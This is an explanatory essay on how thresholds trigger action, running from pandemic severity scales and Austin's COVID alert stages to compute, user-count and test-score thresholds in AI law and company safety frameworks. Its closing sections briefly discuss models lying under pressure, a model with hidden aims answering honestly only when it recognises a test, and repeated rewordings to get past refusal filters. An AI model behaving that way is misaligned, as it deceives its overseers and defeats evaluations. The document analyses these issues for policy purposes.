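In 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the Pandemic Severity Index, which copied the five categories of the hurricane scale. Its metric was the case-fatality ratio, the share of people with the disease who die from it. A pandemic with a ratio below 0.1% was category 1, and one at 2% or more was category 5, the level of the 1918 pandemic. Planners tied measures, including how long schools might close, to the categories.

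To convert the ratio into a number of deaths, the planners also needed an estimate of how many people would fall ill. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017), the CDC guidance that replaced the 2007 version, explains that the index was based on an illness rate of 30%. In a country of 300 million, that means 90 million ill people, so category 5 began at 1.8 million deaths.

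The assumption hid differences in how easily a virus spreads. Suppose two viruses each kill 0.4% of those who fall ill, but one makes 10% of the population ill and the other 40%. In a country of 300 million, the first would kill 120,000 people and the second 480,000. Both would be category 2, though the second would put four times as many patients in hospital if the illnesses were otherwise alike.

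The 2009 pandemic exposed another weakness in the index, because early estimates of the case-fatality ratio were too high and varied widely. Estimates published as late as September 2009 ranged from category 2 to category 5. Later estimates were much lower and correspond to category 1, even after allowing for infections without symptoms.

CDC replaced the Pandemic Severity Index with the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which scores transmissibility and clinical severity separately. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* describes the method. Early in a pandemic, when data are scarce, officials rate each dimension only as lower or higher. Later they use finer scales, drawing on evidence such as how often the illness spreads within households and what share of patients are hospitalized. The case-fatality ratio is now one of several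 severity measures, so a biased early estimate no longer determines the result by itself.

On the finer scales, the 2009 pandemic falls near the middle for transmissibility and towards the bottom for severity. On the old index it would have been category 1, a rating that does not reflect how widely it spread. With both scores, planners can see that the virus infected many people but was rarely fatal, which suggests preparing clinics for a large number of mostly mild cases.

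The framework is harder to turn into an automatic rule because officials must decide which combinations of its two scores call for which measures, such as closing schools. Influenza caused only four widely recognised pandemics between 1918 and 2009, too few to calculate a useful sensitivity for either system. COVID-19 produced far more data, with weekly figures for more than 3,000 US counties over several waves.

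### CDC's COVID-19 Community Levels

In February 2022 CDC began rating each US county's COVID-19 Community Level as low, medium or high, and it recommended masks in indoor public places at the high level. *Scientific Rationale summary COVID 19 Community Levels* (2022) reports that CDC considered and dropped test positivity, occupied intensive care beds and measures of percentage change as indicators. CDC selected new hospital admissions per 100,000 people and the share of inpatient beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, which it described as proxies for the severity of illness and for hospitals' ability to take more patients. It also kept new cases as a possible earlier signal.

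A county's rate of new cases determined which hospital thresholds applied. In a county with fewer than 200 new cases per 100,000 people in a week, the level was high if there were at least 20 new admissions per 100,000 or if COVID-19 patients occupied at least 15% of beds. In a county with 200 or more, the thresholds were 10 admissions or 10% of beds.

CDC picked indicators that correlated with intensive care use and deaths three weeks later. But *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic* (Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield, 2023) reports that CDC did not choose the thresholds to match any particular death rate. A county could therefore know that its level was high but not how many deaths to expect.

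Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski had tried to supply that information in a 2022 evaluation. They treated the high level as if it were a medical test for a dangerous death rate and applied it retrospectively to states and counties during the Delta and Omicron waves. According to Xiang's *The CDC implements a community-level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy*, a high episode began when a place rose to high after at least one week at low or medium, and the researchers then looked at deaths three weeks later.

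The average was 2.6 deaths per 100,000 people a week, and the median was 2.4. At the average rate, about 8,600 people a week would have died nationwide. At county level, roughly 70% of high designations preceded elevated mortality, and the other 30% were false alarms by this standard.

Salomon and Bilinski also tried lower thresholds for cases or admissions. These had higher sensitivity, while CDC's rule had higher specificity and positive predictive value. The death rate after an alarm was lower under the alternatives, as expected when places cross the threshold earlier or in milder waves. Which rule is better depends on whether a missed surge does more harm than an unnecessary mask recommendation. The evaluation showed this tradeoff, but neither it nor CDC's correlations could show which harm is greater.

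CDC replaced the Community Levels in May 2023 with a simpler system that used hospital admissions alone, with thresholds at 10 and 20 per 100,000. The change made little practical difference, because the two systems' ratings had differed in fewer than 1% of counties in a typical week since April 2022. This does not show that the dropped indicators would have been redundant in an earlier wave.

### Why a fixed case count lost its meaning

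The number of reported cases depends on how many people catch the virus and how many of those infections reach the official statistics. When people switched to home tests, many positive results went unreported, so the same reported count could correspond to many more infections than before.

Vaccination and past infection made severe illness less likely, and the Omicron variant was less severe than Delta, so a given number of infections led to fewer deaths.

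These changes do not simply cancel out. Suppose a county reports 200 cases, officials learn of one infection in four, and 0.5% of infected people die. The county has 800 infections, which will lead to about four deaths. A year later it again reports 200 cases, but officials learn of only one infection in ten, and 0.05% of infected people die. The county has 2,000 infections, which will lead to about one death. A fixed threshold for reported cases rates the two situations as equally dangerous, even though the first leads to about four times as many deaths.

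Hospital admissions were less sensitive to changes in home testing, but the same number of admissions also came to indicate fewer deaths. Adjei, Hong and colleagues studied patients hospitalized mainly for COVID-19. In the Delta period, 15.1% of them died in hospital, compared with 4.9% between April and June 2022, even though high-risk groups made up a larger share of patients in the later period.

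### Thresholds that follow the epidemic

Bilinski and colleagues proposed fixing the outcome in advance and letting the threshold change. They defined high mortality as more than one death per 100,000 people a week, roughly the peak of other respiratory viruses in a severe season, and very high mortality as more than two. A rule had to predict whether a state or county would exceed the chosen level three weeks later, which left enough time for public health measures to start having an effect.

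For comparison, they tested fixed thresholds on cases, admissions and bed occupancy, alone and in combination. They selected the best thresholds using indicator data from April to December 2021, then tested them on data from January to September 2022. Testing a rule on later data shows whether it still works after conditions have changed.

The adaptive method repeated the selection every week. It trained a statistical model on the most recent four to 12 weeks for which the researchers already had death counts from three weeks later. The model then estimated each place's chance of high mortality three weeks ahead. If recent admissions had led to fewer deaths than before, it took more admissions to produce the same estimated chance.

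The user also had to state how bad a miss was compared with a false alarm. Let *w* be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and *p* the estimated chance of high mortality. The expected cost of staying silent is then *p* × *w*, and the expected cost of raising the alarm is 1 − *p*. Raising the alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > 1 / (1 + w)

The cutoff is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 33% if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and 67% if a miss is half as bad. An official who wants fewer false alarms can change *w* openly, and outsiders can see what the change means.

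With equal weights, the best fixed thresholds classified states correctly 83% to 87% of the time in the 2021 data but only 45% to 68% in the 2022 data. Their accuracy for counties fell from 73–75% to 54–70%. The adaptive rules lost much less accuracy for states, dropping from 86–89% to 77–83%. During the test period, the best of them beat the Community Levels' accuracy by 12 percentage points for states and 6 for counties.

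A fixed threshold of five weekly admissions per 100,000 was more than 90% accurate at predicting high mortality in states three weeks later in three of the quarters studied, then less than 50% accurate in the second and third quarters of 2022. Its earlier accuracy was partly due to how common high mortality was. In the last quarter of 2021, 94% of state-weeks, weighted by population, were followed by high mortality three weeks later. Raising the alarm in every state every week would therefore have been 94% accurate that quarter, without distinguishing the state-weeks that preceded high mortality from those that didn't. Anyone who reports a threshold's accuracy should also report how common the harm was.

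A very simple rule was also hard to beat. It predicted that states with high mortality now would still have it in three weeks, and that the others would not. This was among the worst fixed rules for states in 2021 and the best in 2022, when the waves were less extreme. A version of the adaptive method that used only admissions and whether mortality was already high did as well as versions with more indicators. Most of the improvement came from updating the threshold.

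In simulations, adaptive thresholds offered no advantage over fixed ones when the link between admissions and deaths stayed constant, and they did worse when waves were extremely sharp. They are also updated using data on deaths, so they cannot detect that a new variant is more lethal until people have died of it. Bilinski and colleagues say that if an unusually deadly variant appears abroad, officials might need to act before the data show a change. They compare their metrics to a fire alarm that sounds once a surge has begun, and do not claim that the method forecasts new surges.

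A moving threshold can also look like a government changing the rules to suit itself. To guard against this, officials in this design publish the chosen outcome, the weights and the updating method before the data come in. They then no longer control the weekly threshold, but they remain answerable for the choices behind it.

### Austin's alert system

In May 2020 the city of Austin, Texas, adopted an alert system based on one number, the seven-day average of daily new COVID-19 hospital admissions in its metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers built the system with the city and its hospitals.

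They had two aims that most people could accept: keep hospitals from running out of room, and spend as little time as possible under strict rules. Intensive care would fill before the ordinary wards, so they set the limit at its capacity of 331 beds for COVID-19 patients. The rule had to keep demand below that limit with at least 95% probability.

The system had four stages (blue, yellow, orange and red), ranging from light precautions to a stay-at-home order. Using Austin's hospital data from 2020, the researchers estimated that blue slowed the virus by 51% and red by 78%, with the other two stages in between. They then simulated a year of the epidemic 300 times and searched for the set of thresholds that met the 95% condition at the lowest cost. In the version calculated in October 2020, yellow began at an average of 10 admissions a day, orange at 20 and red at 120. Once the city entered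 a stage, it had to stay there for at least two weeks.

The cost ratios were a value judgement rather than a measurement. The model counted a day in each stage as ten times as costly as a day in the stage below, so one red day cost as much as 100 yellow days. People who disagreed with those ratios could change them and run the model again, which is impossible with a threshold that officials chose by instinct.

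Yang and colleagues ran 300 new simulations to compare the system with four alternatives. One had only two stages, and another aimed to protect total hospital capacity instead of intensive care. The third used thresholds from France's national system, and the fourth used thresholds from the Harvard Global Health Institute's reopening criteria.

| Policy | Trigger for the red stage | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive care capacity |
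|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | More than 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages | More than 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, total hospital capacity | More than 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| France | COVID-19 patients in more than 60% of intensive care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard | More than 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The first and third rows use the same metric and number of stages, and differ mainly in which limit the researchers tried to protect. Choosing the wrong limit raised the chance of failure from under 3% to 20%.

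France's rule used a metric even closer to the harm, the share of intensive care beds already in use, yet it did worst at preventing overload. By the time 60% of the beds are full, many people who will need the rest have already caught the virus. Austin's metric, new hospital admissions, worked because admissions come earlier in the course of the disease and leave more time to act. They are also close enough to the harm to be reliable, and they avoid the main fault of case counts, which rise and fall with the amount of testing.

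The number of admissions was also hard to manipulate. A restaurant owner had good reason to want the city out of the red stage, but could not lower it by testing fewer people or reporting differently.

The comparison favours Austin's rule because Yang and colleagues fitted its thresholds to the same model they used to test it, whereas the French and Harvard thresholds came from elsewhere. The fresh simulations show that the rule could handle random variation within that model, but they could not show how it would perform if the model was wrong.

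In October 2020, hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity for COVID-19, one of the system's main inputs, from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other conditions and too few staff. Under the original thresholds, peak demand in the median simulation was 255 patients, so with 200 beds the city would have run out in most simulations. Because the researchers had derived the thresholds from capacity, they could see at once that the orange and red alerts had to begin earlier, and they recalculated. The city feared losing public trust, so it waited to announce the change until admissions began to rise, but it left time to explain the new triggers before they took effect.

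Austin entered the red stage on 23 December 2020. The number of intensive care patients peaked at just below 200 on 12 January 2021. The city returned to orange on 9 February and to yellow on 13 March. The thresholds therefore worked as intended, though with almost no margin.

It is less clear how much of that success was due to the system. By 22 March 2021, Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 across Texas and 120 in Houston's Harris County. Yang and colleagues present the lower death rate as a side benefit, but the comparison does not adjust for differences in age, income or health. The peak in intensive care is more relevant because the rule was meant to limit it, but that evidence comes from one winter in one city.

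The rule also relied on people following each stage's restrictions about as well as they had in 2020. If people had grown tired of the restrictions, the same thresholds would have triggered them too late. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, the earlier pilot study for Austin, points out that a citywide average could also mislead, because an outbreak concentrated in nursing homes or among construction workers could raise admissions enough to trigger a lockdown that the rest of the city did not need.

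## Choosing the measure: training compute and number of users

Lawmakers have found no measure for AI as good as hospital admissions were for Austin's planners. They mostly rely on training compute and number of users, which a company can report without testing its model. A law that relies on either has to assume something about what the model can do.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", as assessed with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure,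 according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

A provider can rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands.

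The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, among other criteria in the Act's Recital 111. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

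A lower EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It applies to models that generate language, or images or video from text, and the Commission calls it only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, still falls outside the rules if it can only transcribe speech. The Commission raised the threshold to this value after a public consultation, because several of its smaller reference models were non-commercial research projects that it did not think the Act should cover.

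In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and a separate threshold of 10^23 for models using biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025, but states kept the 10^26 figure. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines compute with revenue. The revenue test spares small firms compliance costs, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, so the developers of two identical models can have different duties because one earns more.

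France and Germany wanted to raise the EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had still not committed to an update. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 left the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law, and Article 51 obliges it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art.

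### How to estimate FLOP

For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. To predict one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

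PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the Commission's annex, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This model falls just short of the 10^23 threshold and used less than 1% of the compute that would create a presumption of systemic risk. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to trigger that presumption. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to trigger it, though few users would notice the difference between the two versions.

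Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these N should be the number in use. According to its developer, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU line. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the line.

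The second method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In another of the annex's examples, training a model with one billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, given in the annex as 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly half the H100's top speed for this kind of calculation.

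The two methods can give very different results. For a model with one billion parameters, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^23 only if the developer trained it on about 108 trillion tokens, many times more than leading models were trained on at the time. With 15 trillion tokens it gives 9 × 10^22, which is about a seventh of the hardware figure and below the 10^23 threshold. The chips may have done work that the formula leaves out, or they may have run well below half speed. A rule that relies on compute therefore has to specify which method takes priority and which work counts.

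The AI Act counts "cumulative" training compute, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large run into several small ones. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

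### Why regulators chose compute

A developer has to reserve chips and plan a large training run in advance, so it usually knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts. No test score is available that early. The EU can therefore ask a provider to notify it as soon as the provider learns that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which may leave time to prepare safeguards before the model exists.

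Compute is also easy to check. The Commission notes that many companies, some of them small, must determine whether the rules apply to them, and that compute combines model size and the amount of data in one figure. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. Regulators can compare a company's figure with the chips and electricity it had available. People can still dispute a FLOP estimate, but mostly over accounting questions that a rule can settle in advance.

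When lawmakers wrote these rules, there was good evidence linking training compute to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the scaling laws behind this link. A model's average prediction error falls predictably as developers add compute and data, and models with lower error tend to perform better on useful tasks. Only a few rich companies could afford the largest training runs. A compute threshold therefore directed regulators towards the most capable models and the firms best able to bear the cost of oversight.

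### How a fixed line loses accuracy

Better training methods let developers build capable models below a fixed compute threshold, while growing training budgets push models over it that are no longer among the most capable. Critics have attacked the same thresholds for opposite reasons. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a July 2024 policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, objected that existing models were unlikely to reach them, although Caputo counts GPT-4, released in 2023, as covered by the EU's. Less than two years later, critics complained that tens of models would soon exceed the EU threshold.

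Cohere lists several ways to improve a model without a matching rise in compute, such as removing duplicate and low-quality training data. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model gains some of the stronger one's ability, but the compute formula counts only the small model's own training. As evidence, Cohere cites models that beat much larger ones, such as its own Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the formula also depends on the amount of training text, so a small model trained on far more text may have used much more compute than its size suggests.

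DeepSeek is a better example, since its main training run was well under the EU threshold. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged both kinds of error in a statement to the law firm Pinsent Masons. He said that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He added that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

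More compute does not always produce a more capable model, even within one company. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it had focused more on the later stages of training. Both models probably exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a threshold set between their compute totals would have caught only the weaker model. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary.

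Reasoning at run time causes a different problem. Some models work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often solve harder problems when they have more computing power for those steps. This computation does not count as training, so a model can become more capable after release while its training FLOP figure stays the same. Caputo also suspected that progress from ever larger initial training runs was coming to an end, which was disputed at the time, but his point about run-time reasoning does not depend on that claim.

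### Do developers stay under the line on purpose?

Cohere warned that compute thresholds could encourage developers to manipulate their compute figures instead of reducing risk. The incentive is real, but Cohere gave no example, and there is no publicly documented case of a developer cutting a training run short to avoid a legal threshold. A capable model trained with less compute than the threshold is weak evidence that its developer was trying to avoid it, since compute is expensive and developers want to save it anyway.

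Internal documents about the decision would be much stronger evidence, as would a cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP with a gap just above it, especially if the cluster appeared only after the rule took effect. That pattern would be hard to find now because many developers do not publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to separate 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25.

### Compute as a first filter

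Defenders of compute thresholds reply that they are only meant to pick out models for a closer look, which is how the Frontier Model Forum would use them. This addresses the problem of false alarms fairly well. If a model exceeds the threshold and turns out to be harmless, the result is an unnecessary evaluation and some paperwork, and in the EU its provider can contest the classification.

Misses are harder to excuse, because a model that passes under a first filter may never get a closer look. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is meant to catch these, but it works only if the Commission hears about the model and has the staff to assess it. Caputo expects that officials with limited resources will depend on the 10^25 line more than the word "presumption" suggests. They can monitor a handful of well-known companies, but if many firms learn to build highly capable models with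 modest training runs, the designation power will become both more necessary and harder to use.

Raising the threshold, as France and Germany wanted, would leave more of these models unexamined. Setting a filter's threshold too low is usually safer than setting it too high, provided that the duties it triggers are light. The EU's presumption triggers a full set of duties, which makes a low threshold harder to justify.

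### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, bases its threshold on number of users instead. A service can come under the strictest tier once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It must then assess the risks it poses, including those to public security, elections, minors and users' health. It must also submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines for breaches can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

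The Commission placed ChatGPT in this tier on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had been publishing user figures for ChatGPT's search function every six months, as the DSA requires.

| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Status under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | Just below the threshold |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | Commission assesses whether it can designate ChatGPT |
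| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | Designated on 31 August 2026 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | Four months to comply, until about the end of the year |

The first figure, which Search Engine Land reported, was nearly four times the previous one. The second, already over two and a half times the threshold, was public by 21 October 2025, according to Travel Tomorrow, and the Commission took more than ten months to act on it. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported that the Commission had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026. The Commission was still deciding when OpenAI published the third figure in late April, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026). Including the compliance period, the extra duties begin about 14 months after the public could see that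 ChatGPT had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page shows that the user count rose by more than half in the meantime.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for designating ChatGPT under the DSA, called the case on user numbers unambiguous and said the open question was whether ChatGPT was a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT writes its own answer and does not always search the web. According to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026), the Commission eventually called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web in response to a prompt.

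The threshold was precise, but applying it still took time because lawmakers had attached it to a category they defined before chatbots became popular. WHO had a similar problem in 2009, when counting countries was easy but officials still had to decide which outbreaks were "sustained". Drafters of a user threshold for AI can avoid part of this delay by applying it to any service that gives the public access to a general-purpose model, whatever kind of service it resembles.

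Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the figure of 159.1 million also leaves out many of ChatGPT's EU users, because it counts only people who used the search function. It is unclear whether the DSA's duties will extend to the ordinary chat function.

Companies supply these user numbers themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were calculated. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists the gaming platform Roblox, designated on the same day, at 46.6 million. An overcount of 4% could wrongly put Roblox over the threshold, whereas OpenAI would have had to overstate its figure more than threefold.

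User counts can also fall. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult site, in May 2025, and the site's extra duties lapsed four months later. A model's cumulative training compute never decreases, so a model cannot lose a compute-based classification in the same way.

### Reach in the AI Act

The AI Act includes user numbers among the criteria for designating a model that has not crossed the compute threshold. Annex XIII requires the Commission to presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach if the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The annex also lists the number of registered end users as a criterion but sets no threshold for it. The Commission must still decide whether to designate a model that meets the 10,000-user threshold.

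"Made available" is a loose test. A model on a large cloud service may be available to 10,000 businesses when only a few use it regularly. Or 50 companies could each build the model into an app with a million customers, so that it reaches 50 million people through only 50 business users.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an outside study of how to measure user numbers better, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, whether through a chat interface or through software that connects to it. It proposes that providers above certain sizes report monthly user counts to the enforcement authority, and that reach be one criterion among several.

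The legal basis for using reach is not entirely clear. One recital to the Act treats high-impact capabilities and reach as alternative reasons to find systemic risk, but the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider could argue that this definition excludes a widely used model that is well behind the frontier.

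### What a user count can and cannot show

The number of users matters most for harms that are small for each person but large in total. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias, such as a chatbot that consistently presents a political question from one side. A slight influence on a hundred million people might change public opinion, even if the model is not especially capable and nobody misuses it. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly occurring already, though they are probably less severe than those people fear from highly capable models.

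The same reasoning applies to rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000 each month, a service with 10,000 users will give it to one person a month, while a service with 159.1 million users will give it to about 15,900.

A user count can also roughly indicate dependence, meaning how many people would be affected if a service failed or changed suddenly. The estimate is rough because a monthly figure counts someone who asked for one recipe the same as someone who uses the model at work all day. A hospital that relies on a model for urgent decisions might add only a few hundred users to the total. Hours of use, or a list of the critical services that rely on a model, would measure dependence better.

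A user count can be a seriously misleading measure of the risk of severe misuse or loss of control. One skilled group with access to a model may be enough to carry out a major cyberattack. A developer may also use a new model only inside the company, where it could write software or run experiments with access to sensitive systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can contribute to harm even if the company never deploys it externally. A model used only internally has no public users, and one that a few dozen partner organisations are testing has almost none, so both would remain far below any threshold in the millions.

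Some of the most dangerous models may have the fewest users, because a careful developer will restrict access to a model it suspects could help with serious attacks. A low user count may therefore reflect a sensible precaution, since fewer people can misuse a restricted model, but it is not evidence that the developer has protected the model against theft or can control it when using it internally.

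## Choosing the measure: a score on one test

Unlike training compute and user numbers, a test score is evidence about the model itself, so it can identify a dangerous model that cost little to train or that only a few partners can use. But a rule based on a score has to name a test, and few companies have committed to one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded 12 companies' frameworks, gave eight of them 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning real help to an attacker, without giving a figure.

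The main exceptions are these:

| Rule | Test and value | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, 2024 | Over 50% on LiveCodeBench | Full testing for dangerous capabilities before much further development or public release | Still listed among company policies in December 2025 |
| xAI, 2025 | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | Condition for deployment | Absent from the June 2026 framework |
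| xAI, 2025 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | Condition for deployment | Absent from the June 2026 framework |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Classified cyber benchmarks, value not public | Voluntary early access for the government | In force, with the process kept secret |

### Magic's coding score

Magic, which builds coding models, wrote its policy before it had a frontier model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes the policy's threshold. When a finished model scores above "50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", a set of programming contest problems, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy. If adequate tests aren't ready by then, it must halt development until they are. Magic is concerned about cyberattacks,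 automated AI research, models that copy themselves and survive on their own, and possibly biological weapons.

The score shows that a small company is getting close to the frontier, where expensive testing becomes worthwhile. This reasoning doesn't assume that solving half of these problems makes a model dangerous. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, applies similar reasoning without a fixed number. It presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if another company's model scores higher on relevant public benchmarks and evaluators have found that model to be definitely below the threshold. METR's template for smaller developers, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, also allows low-cost testing while a model's general capability is well behind the frontier.

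Using a single score to rule out a capability is sensible, because a low result is often more informative than a high one. A model that can't solve coding contest problems is unlikely to automate AI research, but being able to solve them doesn't mean it can do research. A low coding score is much weaker evidence that a model can't help make biological weapons. A developer could train a model mainly on biology papers, and its coding score would reveal little about what it had learned.

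LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from recent contests so that developers can test a model on problems published after its training data ends. The same model can score differently on problems from different months, so a rule that uses a 50% score on this test should also specify the dates of the problems.

### xAI's criteria for refusals and honesty

The framework xAI (2025) published in August set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The company and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had developed a private set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model had to maintain "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". It also needed "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI's December update (2025) kept both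 conditions word for word.

Neither number measures capability. A model with an expert's knowledge of virology would score 0% if it refused every restricted question, and a weak model would score 100% if it attempted every question and got them all wrong. The answer rate describes the model together with its safeguards, including filters that screen conversations for certain topics. This is useful for deciding whether to offer a product to the public, but not for estimating what a thief could do with a stolen copy after removing the filters.

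Such criteria leave out cyber risks that the company itself has described. In December 2025, xAI cited outside tests in which its models were still worse than a human professional at attacking computer systems. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could already meaningfully help attackers develop exploits and plan operations. If xAI's models had gained those abilities in between, neither criterion would have detected the change.

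An average rate can also be a poor guide to what a determined attacker will achieve. If each rewording of a restricted question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are correlated, since a filter that recognises the topic may block all 20, and a trick that works once may work on every question.

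The choice of test matters even more than the threshold value. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model gave improper answers to almost none of the harmful requests in the company's chat test, and to 1–2% when users tried to trick it. On AgentHarm, which gives models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools, the violation rate was 30%. With a limit of 5%, the model would pass the chat test but fail AgentHarm.

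The honesty criterion was weaker still, since a model could lie under pressure 49% of the time and pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model causes a disaster by pursuing aims its developer never intended. That seems largely right, because a model may lie about a product when its instructions push it to, even if it has no aims of its own. A model with hidden aims might also answer honestly whenever it recognised a test, and xAI itself warned that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

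The company did not apply the criterion strictly either. It wrote that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, were not a serious concern, since it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. As noted in the same critique, the criterion had no exception for coding models.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer includes either number. It still refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no values for them, and the final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Dropping two weak criteria may have been reasonable. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid numbers, though there is no evidence that this influenced xAI. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, and a violation is easier to prove when the framework sets a numerical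 limit than when it relies on judgement.

### A classified test for cyber capabilities

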